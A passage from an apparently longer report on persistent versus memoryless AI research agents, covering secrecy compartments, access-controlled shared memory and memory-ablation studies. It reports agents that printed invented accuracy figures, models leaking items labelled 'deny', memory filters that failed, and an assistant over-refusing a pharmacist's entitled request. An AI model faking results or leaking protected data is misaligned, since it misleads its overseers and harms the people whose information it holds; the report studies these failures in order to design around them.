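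Secrecy reduced follow-on invention among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Most of the missing follow-on inventions would have been filed three or four years after the original, and the effect later faded, so Gross describes a lost generation of follow-on work rather than permanently forgotten ideas. The orders also seem to have been effective at keeping the inventions secret, since technical words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

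Secrecy had no detectable effect on how often inventors cited their own earlier patents. They still knew what they had done, so secrecy hindered only other people. This may be the study's most useful lesson for agents, because a fresh instance starts with no more information about earlier work than an outsider has, even if another instance of the same model did that work.

Gross also found no effect for the office's contractors, or for the full sample that included them. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may have protected the follow-on work. But they also had a government customer, so we can't tell from the study whether sharing was the reason.

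Other findings apply less well to AI agents. Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. But the orders denied these firms patent rights as well as keeping their inventions secret, and a research agent doesn't abandon a subject because it can no longer profit from it. Citations are also an indirect measure, because patent examiners added most of them. A citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that one inventor had read the other's work.

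Agents differ from wartime inventors in ways that strengthen both the case for memoryless agents and the case for persistent ones. A laboratory can brief an agent in seconds, while a new employee may need months, so each restart wastes far less time. The laboratory can also run twenty fresh agents in parallel and keep the best result, which makes some repeated work tolerable. If it later opens a compartment, agents can read the whole archive that afternoon, so secrecy might delay follow-on research by weeks instead of years. But a laboratory can also copy a persistent agent's memory to a thousand others, which makes each lesson the agent keeps more valuable than the same lesson in one person's head.

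### Whether a briefing can replace memory

Defenders of fresh instances can answer much of this by pointing to Carlini's compiler. Every session began with an empty context window, yet the agents produced a 100,000-line program that can build a working version of Linux. They relied on introductory files and progress files, which Carlini told them to keep up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches. If good files are enough for a project of this size, a laboratory could discard each agent and brief the next one thoroughly.

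Supporters of persistent agents reply that the briefing then serves as the memory. Carlini's agents inherited a shared folder with the code, progress files and lists of failures, so they were fresh only in that their context windows were empty. Commercial memory features work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one that is also a directory of files that persists between sessions.

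A briefing lets a laboratory check what passes from one agent to the next, as it did with the summary for Dr. Chen. But somebody has to decide what to include before knowing what the next agent will need. If the briefing is short, the next agent may repeat a failure that nobody thought worth mentioning. A briefing long enough to prevent that would contain the failed experiments, the reasons for abandoning them and the links to other teams' work, so it would be as valuable to a thief as a persistent agent's notes. Whoever writes the briefing, whether a person or another agent, must also first read all the work it summarises.

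## The middle position: keep memory but divide it by compartment

The middle position is that an agent's memory can last for years but cover only one compartment of the laboratory's work. Notes on the optimiser, for example, mostly help agents that work on the optimiser, so the laboratory could keep those notes for years and show them only to those agents. It could do the same for every other compartment. Few agents need a briefing that covers the whole laboratory, and such a briefing would be valuable to a thief.

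Software for groups of agents rarely works this way yet. According to Du, the agents usually either share one memory, which exposes private information, or keep separate memories and learn nothing from each other. Du proposes a middle ground in which a managing agent could read summaries of a programming agent's work without seeing the code.

Dr. Chen's question about the training recipe is a good test because the answer is in another team's compartment. Suppose an agent does her job and has to decide which training text to buy. Suppose also that the secret recipe is to train a model on short passages first and longer ones later, which halves the computing power needed if most documents are short but saves little if most are long. In a laboratory with no compartments, the agent searches the company chat, finds the full recipe with its settings and the analysis behind them, and makes a good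 purchase. If the agent is persistent, its notes now contain the recipe too.

### Four designs

The most direct remedy is to give each compartment its own long-lived store. The training team gets one store and the data team another, each with its own search index and encryption keys. When an agent starts a task for the data team, the software gives it only the keys to that team's store. The agent reads the notes, does the work, adds what it learned and stops. The next agent on the team starts from the updated notes.

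A single store with a filter is cheaper to run but easy to get wrong. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a documentation page from the database company Neo4j, warns that one of the company's search functions accepts a session identifier without using it to filter by conversation. Developers who then filter a page of results themselves can miss relevant notes, and their filter "does not create an access-control boundary". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for separate keys for each compartment, and few or no shared databases between the sensitive ones, at the second-strictest of their five levels. With separate stores, the buying agent can use everything the data team has learned about suppliers and file formats, but it has no access to the recipe, so its question remains unanswered.

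A second design keeps the memory but discards the agent. Infosys' *Disposable Intelligence* describes a customer-support prototype by Praveen Manjunath, an engineer there. A controlling program classifies each request, starts a specialist agent with only the tools and permissions for that request, and shuts it down afterwards. This caused trouble when a customer asked about an order and wanted to change its delivery address a few minutes later, because the first agent no longer existed. Manjunath considered keeping agents running longer, but instead had the controlling program store the conversation and give each new agent the relevant part.

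After tuning, the agents completed more than 93% of tasks, and response times fell from about 25 seconds to just over one. Manjunath doesn't compare them with persistent agents, and he concedes that a research assistant improves when it remembers earlier investigations. Support requests are also short, and it's fairly obvious which part of the conversation the next agent needs, which isn't guaranteed in research.

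The laboratory also has to decide what to store. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a workspace that holds the task specification, data and tool settings, output and version history, but never the conversation, the agent's reasoning or its tool logs. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can only query it or try it with their own data. For the buying agent, this would keep the final shopping list but discard the record of the afternoon it spent finding out that a cheap archive was full of duplicates. A research version would therefore need a place to record failures. Du suggests that scientific agents use memory as a ledger that lists each hypothesis with its evidence and a level of confidence, though most current systems handle confidence poorly or not at all. The level of confidence matters because one failed run seldom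 proves that a method can't work.

A third design puts notes in a common system but checks permissions at every search. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, attach to each note a permanent record of when it was written, for which user, by which agents and from which resources. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, it can retrieve only the notes in

$$\mathcal{M}(u,a,t) = \{\, m : \mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t)\ \text{and}\ \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t) \,\}$$

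Here $\mathcal{A}(m)$ is the set of agents that contributed to note $m$, and $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ is the set that user $u$ may call on at time $t$. $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is the set of resources behind the note, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ is the set that agent $a$ may open at time $t$. A note has to pass both tests.

Suppose an agent on the training team compares the recipe with the data catalogue and writes a note saying that the savings vanish on legal contracts. The note's $\mathcal{R}(m)$ contains both sources. The buying agent may open the catalogue but not the recipe, so its searches don't return the note. If the laboratory clears the buying agent for the recipe in June and withdraws the clearance in July, the agent can find the note only while it is cleared. Anything it wrote after reading the note will also become unavailable to it in July, but only if the software passed the recipe's label on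 to the new text.

The system has to check permissions before the model reads anything. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants, put the correct "allow" or "deny" label beside each item in the prompts of five models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models still disclosed between 71% and 99% of the items marked "deny", and the labels helped the larger models no more than the smaller ones. Leading models are much bigger and probably obey such labels more often, but secrecy shouldn't depend on the model obeying them. The system in *AIM* (2026) applies its rules in the search index instead, so other users' agents can't retrieve a note marked private.

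These three designs keep the recipe from the buying agent, but they also fail to give the agent the fact it needs. The fourth design passes a cleaned summary between compartments through an intermediary who has clearance for the source. Under the informal need-to-know sharing in the RAND scenario, a manager asks the head of the training team, who writes a few lines on how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. The agent receives those lines but not the recipe. However, the head of the team has relied on personal judgement, and the data team's store holds the lines as an ordinary note. A year later, people may have forgotten that the lines came from a secret source.

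At the next level, a researcher with clearance prepares the summary. The software tags it with its origin and classification, logs the transfer, and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. The agent might receive a short table of expected savings for several mixes of text. It can make the same purchase as before, and its notes now contain a labelled table instead of a recipe. The stricter levels add a second approver and a marker unique to each recipient. At the strictest level, two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media.

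### Notes on what failed

Negative results are a harder case than the recipe, because they are among the most useful things an agent can remember and a rival could use them to learn where not to look. In an invented example, an agent keeps two notes. The first is that a storage library's batch-read call hangs when more than 64 processes use it. The second is that training two half-size models and merging them stops helping above ten billion parameters, which took three attempts and six weeks to find out.

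The first note would save a colleague's agent an hour. It would help a rival only if the rival used the same library, and then the rival's own engineers would soon find the bug. The laboratory can put such notes in a shared bug registry that every agent reads. The second note would save anyone about to try the method, including a competitor, six weeks and a lot of machine time.

A note's value to both the laboratory and a rival grows with $f$, the resources wasted by repeating the failure. If the rival has a probability $p$ of trying the same thing, the note saves it $pf$ on average. The laboratory therefore can't protect itself by sharing only its most useful failures, since those tend to be the ones most worth stealing. The two notes differ in $p$, which is close to zero for a fault in private software and may be substantial for an idea that any good researcher or model would think of.

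Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count discoveries about how performance changes with scale as insights, a category that would include the merging result. They also suggest that a company might keep future research directions in a separate compartment. A long enough list of dead ends would reveal some of those directions by elimination.

Some notes mix information that other teams need with information that should stay secret. If an agent reports that the data loader crashes "when passages get longer partway through a run", the note is a useful bug report, but it also reveals the training recipe. Someone with clearance could rewrite it to say that the loader crashes when the size of a batch changes, which is all that other teams need to know. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates deciding which notes become shared and lasting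 from deciding who may read them. For notes about failures, the first decision needs a person or agent who understands what an outsider could learn from them.

If the merging result stays in one compartment, another team may spend the same six weeks on it. To avoid this, the laboratory could let agents ask whether anyone has tried an idea. They would receive only a yes or a no, and a yes would direct them to a person who can say more. A yes would reveal less if it covered both failed ideas and ideas in secret use. But an intruder who asked about two hundred ideas would still learn the outline of the laboratory's research, so the service would need to log questions and limit their number.

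### What access-controlled memory has cost in tests

Tests of published systems give some idea of what agents lose when their memory is divided, although none involves frontier AI research. To measure how much work sharing saves, Rezazadeh and colleagues gave five simulated users questions about 609 news articles, divided among six specialist agents. When half of the questions overlapped, a fully shared memory spared agents repeat lookups and cut calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, but accuracy was only slightly better.

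That experiment had no access restrictions, so the 61% can't serve as an estimate for a divided memory. In a second experiment, four business roles had different permissions, and partial sharing still reduced the number of calls. The questions had no correct answers, so nobody knows whether the restrictions made the responses worse. In a third experiment, five users gained access to science databases step by step and then lost it. Accuracy rose as permissions expanded and fell as they shrank, which is consistent with the concern that need-to-know restrictions make research less accurate. The researchers counted calls instead of measuring delays, and they acknowledge that their models could still occasionally break the rules.

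*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a live commercial service called MemClaw. Three of the five authors work for the vendor, which makes the unflattering results more credible. MemClaw can limit a note to one agent, a team or a whole customer organisation. The researchers created four teams of six agents, planted eight secrets and had every agent search for each one. Of 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 (44%) returned the secret, and 4 of the 28 permitted searches missed it. In a separate test, 80 searches by agents from other teams found no secrets, so 44% isn't a dependable leak rate for the service, but the first test does show that a team filter can fail.

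A simpler fault let an agent fetch another team's notes by looking them up directly by identifier. The service identified which agent was asking but checked only which customer that agent belonged to. A laboratory that had only read the design would have believed its compartments were working. The vendor fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed.

The median search took 0.73 seconds and the median write 1.84 seconds, which is trivial next to an experiment that runs overnight. The service's handling of contradictory notes is more worrying for research. In a test of such notes, it rejected 206 of 400 writes, mostly as duplicates, before its contradiction check could examine them. This was partly because the test notes were repetitive, and when the service accepted both notes of a pair, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But "merging fails above ten billion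 parameters" and "merging works above ten billion parameters" differ by one word. If the service discards the second as a copy of the first, a false negative result could steer agents away from a good idea for years.

*GateMem* (2026) provides the clearest figures on lost usefulness. It contains 91 invented histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households, in which many people talk to an assistant with one shared memory. Its 2,218 questions test whether the assistant helps people who are entitled to an answer, withholds protected information from everyone else, and forgets what it has agreed to delete. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An access failure means the assistant revealed protected information, or answered when it should have refused or withheld part of the answer.

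| How the assistant used the history | Useful answers, medical | Access failures, medical | Useful answers, office | Access failures, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all of it | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Searched it without access rules | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Searched it with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |

In the office histories, adding the rules cut access failures by a third without reducing usefulness. In the medical ones, it cut failures by more than half but also removed over two fifths of the useful answers. Some of that loss came from excessive caution, as when a system refused to give a pharmacist a medication list she was entitled to see. A laboratory can't tell from these results which case its own research would resemble.

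Having the model read the full history looks best in the medical column, but histories in *GateMem* average only about 5,000 tokens, and a laboratory's records would never fit in a context window. This approach also relies on the model to withhold secrets it has already read, and it failed on a third of the protected questions in the office histories. Even with access rules, GPT-5.4 mishandled 4% to 16% of questions about deleted information, depending on the setting.

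### Objections

All four designs depend on labels, and a model will sometimes label notes wrongly. *AIM* relies on automatic sorting into private and shared, so its index would strictly enforce any wrong label. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which information leaked between users through innocent use, with no attacker involved.

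The best answer is to take a note's label from the record of what the agent opened, as ADEPT-50 did, and let only a person with clearance lower it. This replaces many of the leaks with notes that too few agents can read, which causes problems too. Good records could also help a laboratory that discovers a bad label find the notes that descended from it, since Margalit and colleagues traced all 50 chains of four linked notes back to their origins in the MemClaw test.

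Anyone writing a summary has to choose between leaking information and misleading the reader. Suppose the cleared researcher knows that long documents reduce the recipe's savings, and that most of the code on offer comes in long files. If the researcher cautiously writes that code reduces the savings, the buying agent rejects short scripts, which would have been fine, and buys long legal contracts, which are worse. If the researcher writes more frankly that document length is the problem, the agent buys well but can now guess that the recipe treats short and long passages differently.

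A way around this is to send the question to an agent cleared to know the secret, instead of sending part of the secret to whoever is asking. The data team could pass its list of 200 text collections to a fresh agent with clearance for the recipe, and receive the best twenty. Twenty names reveal less than a rule about length, although an agent that made the same request every week could eventually work out the pattern. The laboratory could also test a draft summary by giving it to an agent that knows nothing else and asking it to reconstruct the recipe. Failure to reconstruct it would be encouraging but insufficient, since the real recipient knows more than the test agent. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) similarly cautions that low leakage in its tests doesn't justify a shared memory without access control and privacy review.

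The intermediary could also accumulate secrets. If one long-lived agent wrote every summary for every team, it would soon hold as much information as the persistent agent that the compartments were meant to replace. The laboratory can avoid this by starting a new intermediary for each transfer and letting it read only one compartment and one question. It's harder to do the same for the controlling program that chooses each agent's material, or for the people who approve transfers. At the strictest RAND level, requests go through staff who may see who is asking whom but not the technical content. Even so, a sudden run of requests from the data team to the training team would suggest to those staff that the two are working on the same thing.

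Requests between compartments also add delay. Suppose a typical task takes four hours, and a request to another compartment takes eight hours to approve. If one task in twenty needs such a request, the average delay is 24 minutes per task, or 10%. If three in ten need one, it is 2.4 hours, or 60%. The laboratory can stop an agent while it waits and start another when the answer arrives, so the delay adds more to elapsed time than to machine time. It can also reuse approved summaries for common questions, but this doesn't help with new ones.

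The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about security measures that slow work down. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security meant lost productivity, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets justified the loss. The loss is likely to be greatest for researchers who combine ideas from several fields. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out AI research as a place where the strictest rule, one compartment per person, would be hard to apply.

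## How much research output is lost without memory

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how much research output agents lose without memory. Such a test would let half of a laboratory's agents keep their old notes, start the other half fresh for every task, and compare the two groups after a few months. The closest controlled experiments use smaller or older models on short, well-defined problems, and the longest real project had no control group. Most of the experiments also change something other than memory, so their headline percentages don't measure the effect of memory alone.

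### Rediscovering the same bug

The largest controlled test is about a simple kind of memory, a list of things that crash. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied AIDE and ML-Master, two open-source agents that write programs to make predictions from tables of data. Both agents build a tree of programs. They draft several, run them, and add branches by repairing the ones that crash and improving the ones that work. When a program crashes, only the next attempt on the same branch gets the error message, so another branch can make the same mistake later. A branch is therefore like a fresh instance that inherits its predecessor's code but has no record of failures on other branches.

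Au and colleagues gave all the branches a shared registry of bugs. After a crash, the software briefly summarizes from the error message what failed and why, and adds the fix if a later attempt produces one. Every branch then receives the list of banned commands and known fixes before it writes new code. A typical entry records that an option no longer exists in the installed version of LightGBM, a machine-learning library, and gives the replacement.

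Both agents ran with and without the registry on nine tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Each combination ran ten times, for two hours on 22 processor cores, with OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model writing the code. A run earned a gold medal if its score would have placed it in the top tenth of the human entrants.

| | AIDE, original | AIDE with registry | ML-Master, original | ML-Master with registry |
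|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medals in 90 runs | 22 | 38 | 18 | 29 |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With the registry, the share of attempts in AIDE's logs that hit a bug already seen in the same run fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the average number of attempts needed to get past a bug fell from 6.4 to 1.4. In one run on a rainfall task, the original AIDE used an outdated LightGBM option in its first program and kept using it, and 72 of its 74 programs failed. In the matching run with the registry, 31 of 39 programs worked. The best of them combined three models and scored 0.952, compared with 0.875 for the original (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

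Without the registry, AIDE won 42% fewer golds and ML-Master 38% fewer. Most of that loss comes from two tasks. With the registry, AIDE went from no golds to ten out of ten on the rainfall task, and ML-Master did the same on a task about satellite-navigation signals. Those tasks account for ten of AIDE's sixteen extra golds and ten of ML-Master's eleven. On the other eight tasks combined, ML-Master gained only one gold. The lack of memory seems to have done severe damage when a single persistent bug blocked the whole task, and fairly little otherwise.

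The 46% figure also overstates the lost computing time, because a program that crashes usually stops early, while a working one has to train its model to the end. AIDE produced 2,889 working programs with the registry and 2,464 without it, a gain of 17%. Across runs, the number of working programs was only weakly correlated with the final score (0.22).

This gain can't all be credited to memory either. Along with the registry, Au and colleagues added fixed rules that permanently abandon a branch when a program times out or leaves an empty log. On a slow task, those rules could save a lot of time even if branches shared no information. The published comparison tests the registry and the rules together against the original agents, so it doesn't separate their effects. The original ML-Master also passed some results between branches, so its 18 golds are a poor estimate of what an agent with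 no memory would win.

When the researchers pushed ML-Master to tune its settings more thoroughly, though, it wrote code that crashed. Its memory recorded each crash but not the cause, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach. A useful negative result has to include the reason for the failure, which in more sensitive research may be what a laboratory wants to hide.

This test could overstate or understate the loss in a real laboratory. All the branches worked on the same problem with the same software, so they had far more chances to repeat each other's bugs than agents on unrelated tasks would have. But a laboratory's experiments can last much longer than two hours, so each repeated bug can waste much more. The most important point for the argument about secrecy is that the registry contained shareable facts about software, like the earlier note about a storage library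 that hangs. Even a very secretive laboratory could therefore avoid most of the loss that Au and colleagues measured.

### What a repeated failure costs

In Amazon's book-recommendation project, Chandran and colleagues counted about five repeated failures in the more expensive of two systems, or about 8% of that system's experiments. These overnight failures used between 45 and 95 hours on machines with several graphics processors, at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

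The same habit would have wasted little time in the cheaper system, where an experiment took between 6 and 52 minutes. Six repeats of the test with 100 training passes would have wasted about five hours at most.

These agents received summaries of recent experiments and an instruction file that passed from each job to the next. No group worked without those records, so the 8% does not measure the effect of having no memory. Agents with no records would presumably have repeated more failures, but nobody knows how many more. Amazon's report gives a realistic value for $f$ in the restart-cost model, the time a repeated failure wastes, but does not show how much memory reduces $q$, the chance of repeating one.

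The report also attributes the failure of 18% of experiments on the expensive system to crashes, memory shortages and similar faults, more than twice the share lost to repeats. In the worst run on the cheaper system, 11 of 30 experiments failed in a row because the scoring program couldn't process the larger batches within its ten-minute limit, and a person had to step in. Chandran and colleagues class this as an infrastructure problem, but the system also failed to learn from its earlier attempts, so the estimated loss from poor memory depends on whether such failures are included.

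Amazon's later gains don't settle the question either. The share of test purchases among the top six recommendations eventually reached 6.90%, with help from the agent that reviewed the history when progress stalled. But the agents had also run more experiments by then, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out as the reason for the gains. The 6.90% was also the best result from eleven test dates, which averaged 6.18%.

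### Reading earlier agents' papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) came closer to a memory ablation on AI research itself. It introduced a server where research agents deposit their papers and search for earlier ones. A team of agents running mainly on OpenAI's o3-mini had to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to reason in ways that raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For each paper, the agents read earlier work, planned a method, wrote the code, ran the test and wrote up the result. Forty papers in a row took about 51 hours and cost $92.

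The agents normally read five of their own earlier papers and five from a public archive before starting a new one. In the ablation, they could read only the public papers. GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% with no help. Agents without access to their own papers raised this to between 73.4% and 73.8% and made little progress after about ten papers, while agents with access reached 78.2%. Losing access therefore removed about 55% of the improvement, or 4.4 of 8 percentage points.

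This is probably the best single estimate of how much memory adds to cumulative research, though it is a generous one. The agents worked for about two days on improving an AI system, and the papers served as their long-term memory.

The agents chose their best method by its score on the same 500 problems used for the final result. A score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the highest score among forty methods will usually be partly luck. This applies to both groups, but agents that build on earlier winners can also fit their methods more and more closely to those problems. The winning method also helped GPT-4o mini on three other tests, raising its score from 63.1% to 70.8% on one of them, so the improvement wasn't all luck. But those tests compared the winning method with using no method, not with the best method from the group without memory.

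The two groups probably also differed in how much they read, since one had ten papers for each project and the other only five. And the task suited memory unusually well. Schmidgall and Moor found that the most successful methods were mainly variations on existing ones. An agent that can't see the last good idea is at a serious disadvantage when progress consists of small changes to it. Research that starts from a new question might suffer less without memory.

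Some of the papers also contained false results, because agents occasionally wrote programs that printed invented accuracy figures. Schmidgall and Moor therefore checked the code and output by hand before counting a result. A laboratory that let thousands of agents read each other's reports would have to do the same on a much larger scale, or the memory would spread errors along with discoveries.

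A second experiment is directly relevant to the middle position because it separates the effect of remembering one's own work from that of reading other teams' work. Three teams of agents worked on the same problem at once, wrote forty papers each, and could read one another's papers as soon as they appeared. Their best methods averaged 78.7%. The average was 77.4% in three additional runs where a team worked alone and built on its own papers. Sharing between teams therefore added about 1.3 points, compared with the 4.4 points a team gained from access to its own past work.

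If that ratio held elsewhere, a laboratory that kept memory inside compartments would preserve most of the benefit. But the difference of 1.3 points is too small to support a firm conclusion, and all three teams were pursuing the same goal, so they had few unexpected findings to share. Sharing had a clearer effect on speed. The three teams together passed 76% after seven papers, while the single team needed 23. The three teams also cost $280 in total, about three times as much as the single team, and sometimes tested the same idea at the same time.

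### Memory in a system that writes whole papers

A more recent ablation, in *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger models and a wider range of subjects. The paper's system takes a topic, proposes an idea, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. It has two long-term stores. The memory holds the history of a user's projects, including failed hypotheses, and the skill bank holds short general rules, such as how to fix a common error. The researchers tested the system on 20 topics from seven areas of machine learning. Anthropic's Claude invented the topics and played the human researcher, and a language model judged how original the ideas were.

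| Version | Runs completed | Accuracy of the method it produced | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 0.684 | 4.96 |
| Without memory | 93.5% | 0.659 | 4.40 |
| Without skill bank | 84.9% | 0.648 | 3.77 |

Losing the memory lowered accuracy by about 4% and the novelty score by 11%. Losing the general rules lowered all three measures more. This fits the bug-registry experiment, where short practical notes also helped a lot.

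The table probably understates what long-term memory can do. The full system's scores match those from its first round of testing, when it had no earlier rounds to remember, so the memory that was removed would have held mostly records from earlier stages of the same project. A fresh instance that handled a whole project could keep all those records and delete them at the end.

Later rounds better show the effect of carrying memory forward. The system worked on the same topics twice more with its stores intact. By the third round, the average cost per topic had fallen from $4.16 to $1.43 and the running time from 2.2 hours to just over one, while accuracy had risen from 0.684 to 0.755. If a laboratory wiped the system after every round and paid the first-round price each time, three rounds would cost $12.47 per topic instead of $8.13, or 53% more, and the results would presumably stay at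 the first-round level.

But a third attempt at the same topic is close to the best case for memory, and a laboratory seldom does the same project three times. The system also trained its planning model on the user's feedback between rounds, which changed the model's weights. Xu and colleagues had no group that repeated the topics without memory, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the system's notes and how much from the training. When three doctoral-level researchers tried the system on their own tasks, the benefit varied widely. Accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.79 over three rounds for one and from 0.82 to 0.83 for another.

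### Problems that span several sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can use what it worked out in earlier sessions to answer a later question, whereas the experiments so far measure finished projects. Its tasks include shopping, travel planning and web searches, but the most relevant are 40 chains of questions in mathematics and 20 in physics, all taken from research papers. Specialists broke each paper's main claim into the steps that lead up to it and turned every step into a question. In one mathematics chain, the fifth question requires the answers to the second and third. The agent starts each question in a new session, and only its memory system carries anything over.

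The table gives the share of chains in which the agent, running on GPT-5-mini, answered the final question correctly.

| What the agent kept from earlier sessions | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, placed in its context window | 21% | 50% |
| Raw records, searched by meaning | 25% | 50% |
| Condensed notes (a system called Mem0) | 18% | 25% |
| Condensed notes (a system called Letta) | 11% | 45% |

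These comparisons are between kinds of memory, so they don't show what an agent with none would score. They do suggest that an agent can lose a good deal even when its memory nominally covers everything. The five systems that condense or reorganise their notes averaged 16% in mathematics and 33% in physics, while the four that search stored records averaged 23% and 48%. One chain is worth 2.5 points in mathematics and 5 in physics, so the gaps between individual systems mean little, but the averages differ in the same direction in both subjects. When He and colleagues retested some of the systems with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 37% of the mathematics chains with either the whole history or a search of raw records, and 16% or 17% with condensed notes.

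A likely reason is that a proof needs the exact earlier result, and a summary may keep only the gist. A laboratory that briefs each new agent with a cleaned-up summary runs the same risk.

Placing the whole history in the context window works poorly when the history is long. In the web-search tasks, where records can exceed 120,000 tokens, it led to the right final answer 6% of the time, against 28% for a keyword search of past records. Success rates fell as the number of linked steps grew, and no method was reliable over long chains. Memory also doesn't make up for an agent that is too weak for the task. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel-planning tasks with every kind of memory, even with partial credit.

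Du's survey gives two much larger figures for the value of memory, but neither is a sound estimate of what a research agent loses in a reset. Du writes that completion rates in *MemoryArena* fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with active memory had to rely on a long context window instead. The main results in *MemoryArena*, by He and colleagues, do not show this drop. No system completed more than 60% of the tasks in any category, and keeping the whole history was often as good as using a memory system. Du also writes that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library. But a table in the same survey gives 15.3 as Voyager's advantage over earlier Minecraft agents, which is a different comparison.

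An agent may also ignore a relevant note that it has been given, as Amazon's agents did with the warning about 100 training passes. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy at Meta. They added a second agent to keep notes on the current task and decide when to interrupt the working agent with a reminder, for example that a command has already failed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. Well-timed reminders also worked better than just leaving the notes where the working agent could read them.

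All of this memory stays within a single task, so a laboratory could keep its benefit despite resets by giving each fresh instance the same helper and deleting the notes afterwards. The experiment is more useful as a clue about stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only about 2.5 points on each set of tasks, which might mean that better models need less help remembering. But the helper ran on Opus 4.6, so the weaker Sonnet was also getting advice from a stronger model, which could explain part of its larger gain. Au and colleagues expect memory to become more valuable as agents take on more ambitious research. Their expectation and the idea that better models need less help could both be true if those models waste less time on small bugs but work on projects with more history worth knowing.

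### The losses that no experiment has captured

| Study | What the agents lacked | Result without it, then with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au and colleagues, AIDE | Shared bug registry and stopping rules | 22 and 38 golds; 73 and 90 valid runs | Tested two changes together |
| Au and colleagues, ML-Master | The same | 18 and 29 golds; 90 valid runs in both | The original agent already had some memory |
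| Chandran and colleagues | Nothing removed | About five experiments of 9 to 19 hours lost to repeats | No group without memory |
| Schmidgall and Moor, one team | Its own earlier papers | At most 73.8%, and 78.2% | Chose the best methods on the test problems |
| Schmidgall and Moor, three teams | Other teams' papers | 77.4% and 78.7% on average | Small difference; every team had the same goal |
| Xu and colleagues, NanoResearch | Project memory | 93.5% and 100% of runs completed; novelty 4.40 and 4.96 | Little history to remember; a model judged novelty |
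| He and colleagues | Nothing removed; compared types of memory | Mathematics chains: 16% with memory systems, 23% with record search | No group without memory |
| Wu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 | Reminders during a task | 37.6% and 45.9% on command-line tasks | Memory within one task; a stronger model wrote the reminders |

These results shouldn't be averaged into one percentage, because gold medals, exam scores and machine hours measure different things and several of the rows don't involve a reset. For a laboratory that discards its agents but keeps a good registry of bugs, the loss on routine programming could be small. On a problem where each result builds on the last, Schmidgall and Moor give some reason to fear losing half of the progress, at least when the next agent can't read earlier reports.

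The table omits some losses because they build up too slowly for these experiments to measure. An agent that works on one subject for six months may learn which results to distrust. A researcher whose agents keep forgetting may have to type the same correction every week. Neither effect would be noticeable in a two-hour run, and Amazon's twelve-week run had no memoryless group for comparison.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that the tests don't measure the value of connections between fields. Schmidgall and Moor designed their server partly so that a finding on one topic could help agents working on another, but every team in their experiments was trying to improve the same mathematics score. The other controlled tests also gave agents one self-contained problem at a time. None of them compared agents that could read several teams' research with agents confined to one team's. The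 figures in the table therefore don't include any important ideas a laboratory might miss by keeping its teams' research separate.

The wartime patent study measured follow-on work that secrecy delayed, but only among human inventors. A laboratory could look for the same effect among agents by picking a discovery from its archives that combined two teams' results. It could restore both teams' files to the week before the discovery, then compare how often agents find the idea when they can read both sets of files and when they can read only one. The model's training data would have to exclude the discovery. Even then, the test would cover only connections that somebody eventually made.

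## When forgetting costs little or helps

In the experiments that found large losses, agents mostly did work that built on their earlier tasks. If a laboratory's tasks are largely unrelated, an agent may have nothing worth remembering. A long history can also make an agent worse at its current task.

### A test that found no benefit

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, tested a group of cooperating agents that answer questions, often from long documents. The system stores its reasoning on each question and adds it to the prompt when a similar question comes up. The researchers ran eight sets of questions with this memory on and off, using 100 questions per set in each condition. Memory raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval -1.1 to +4.6), so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a modest gain.

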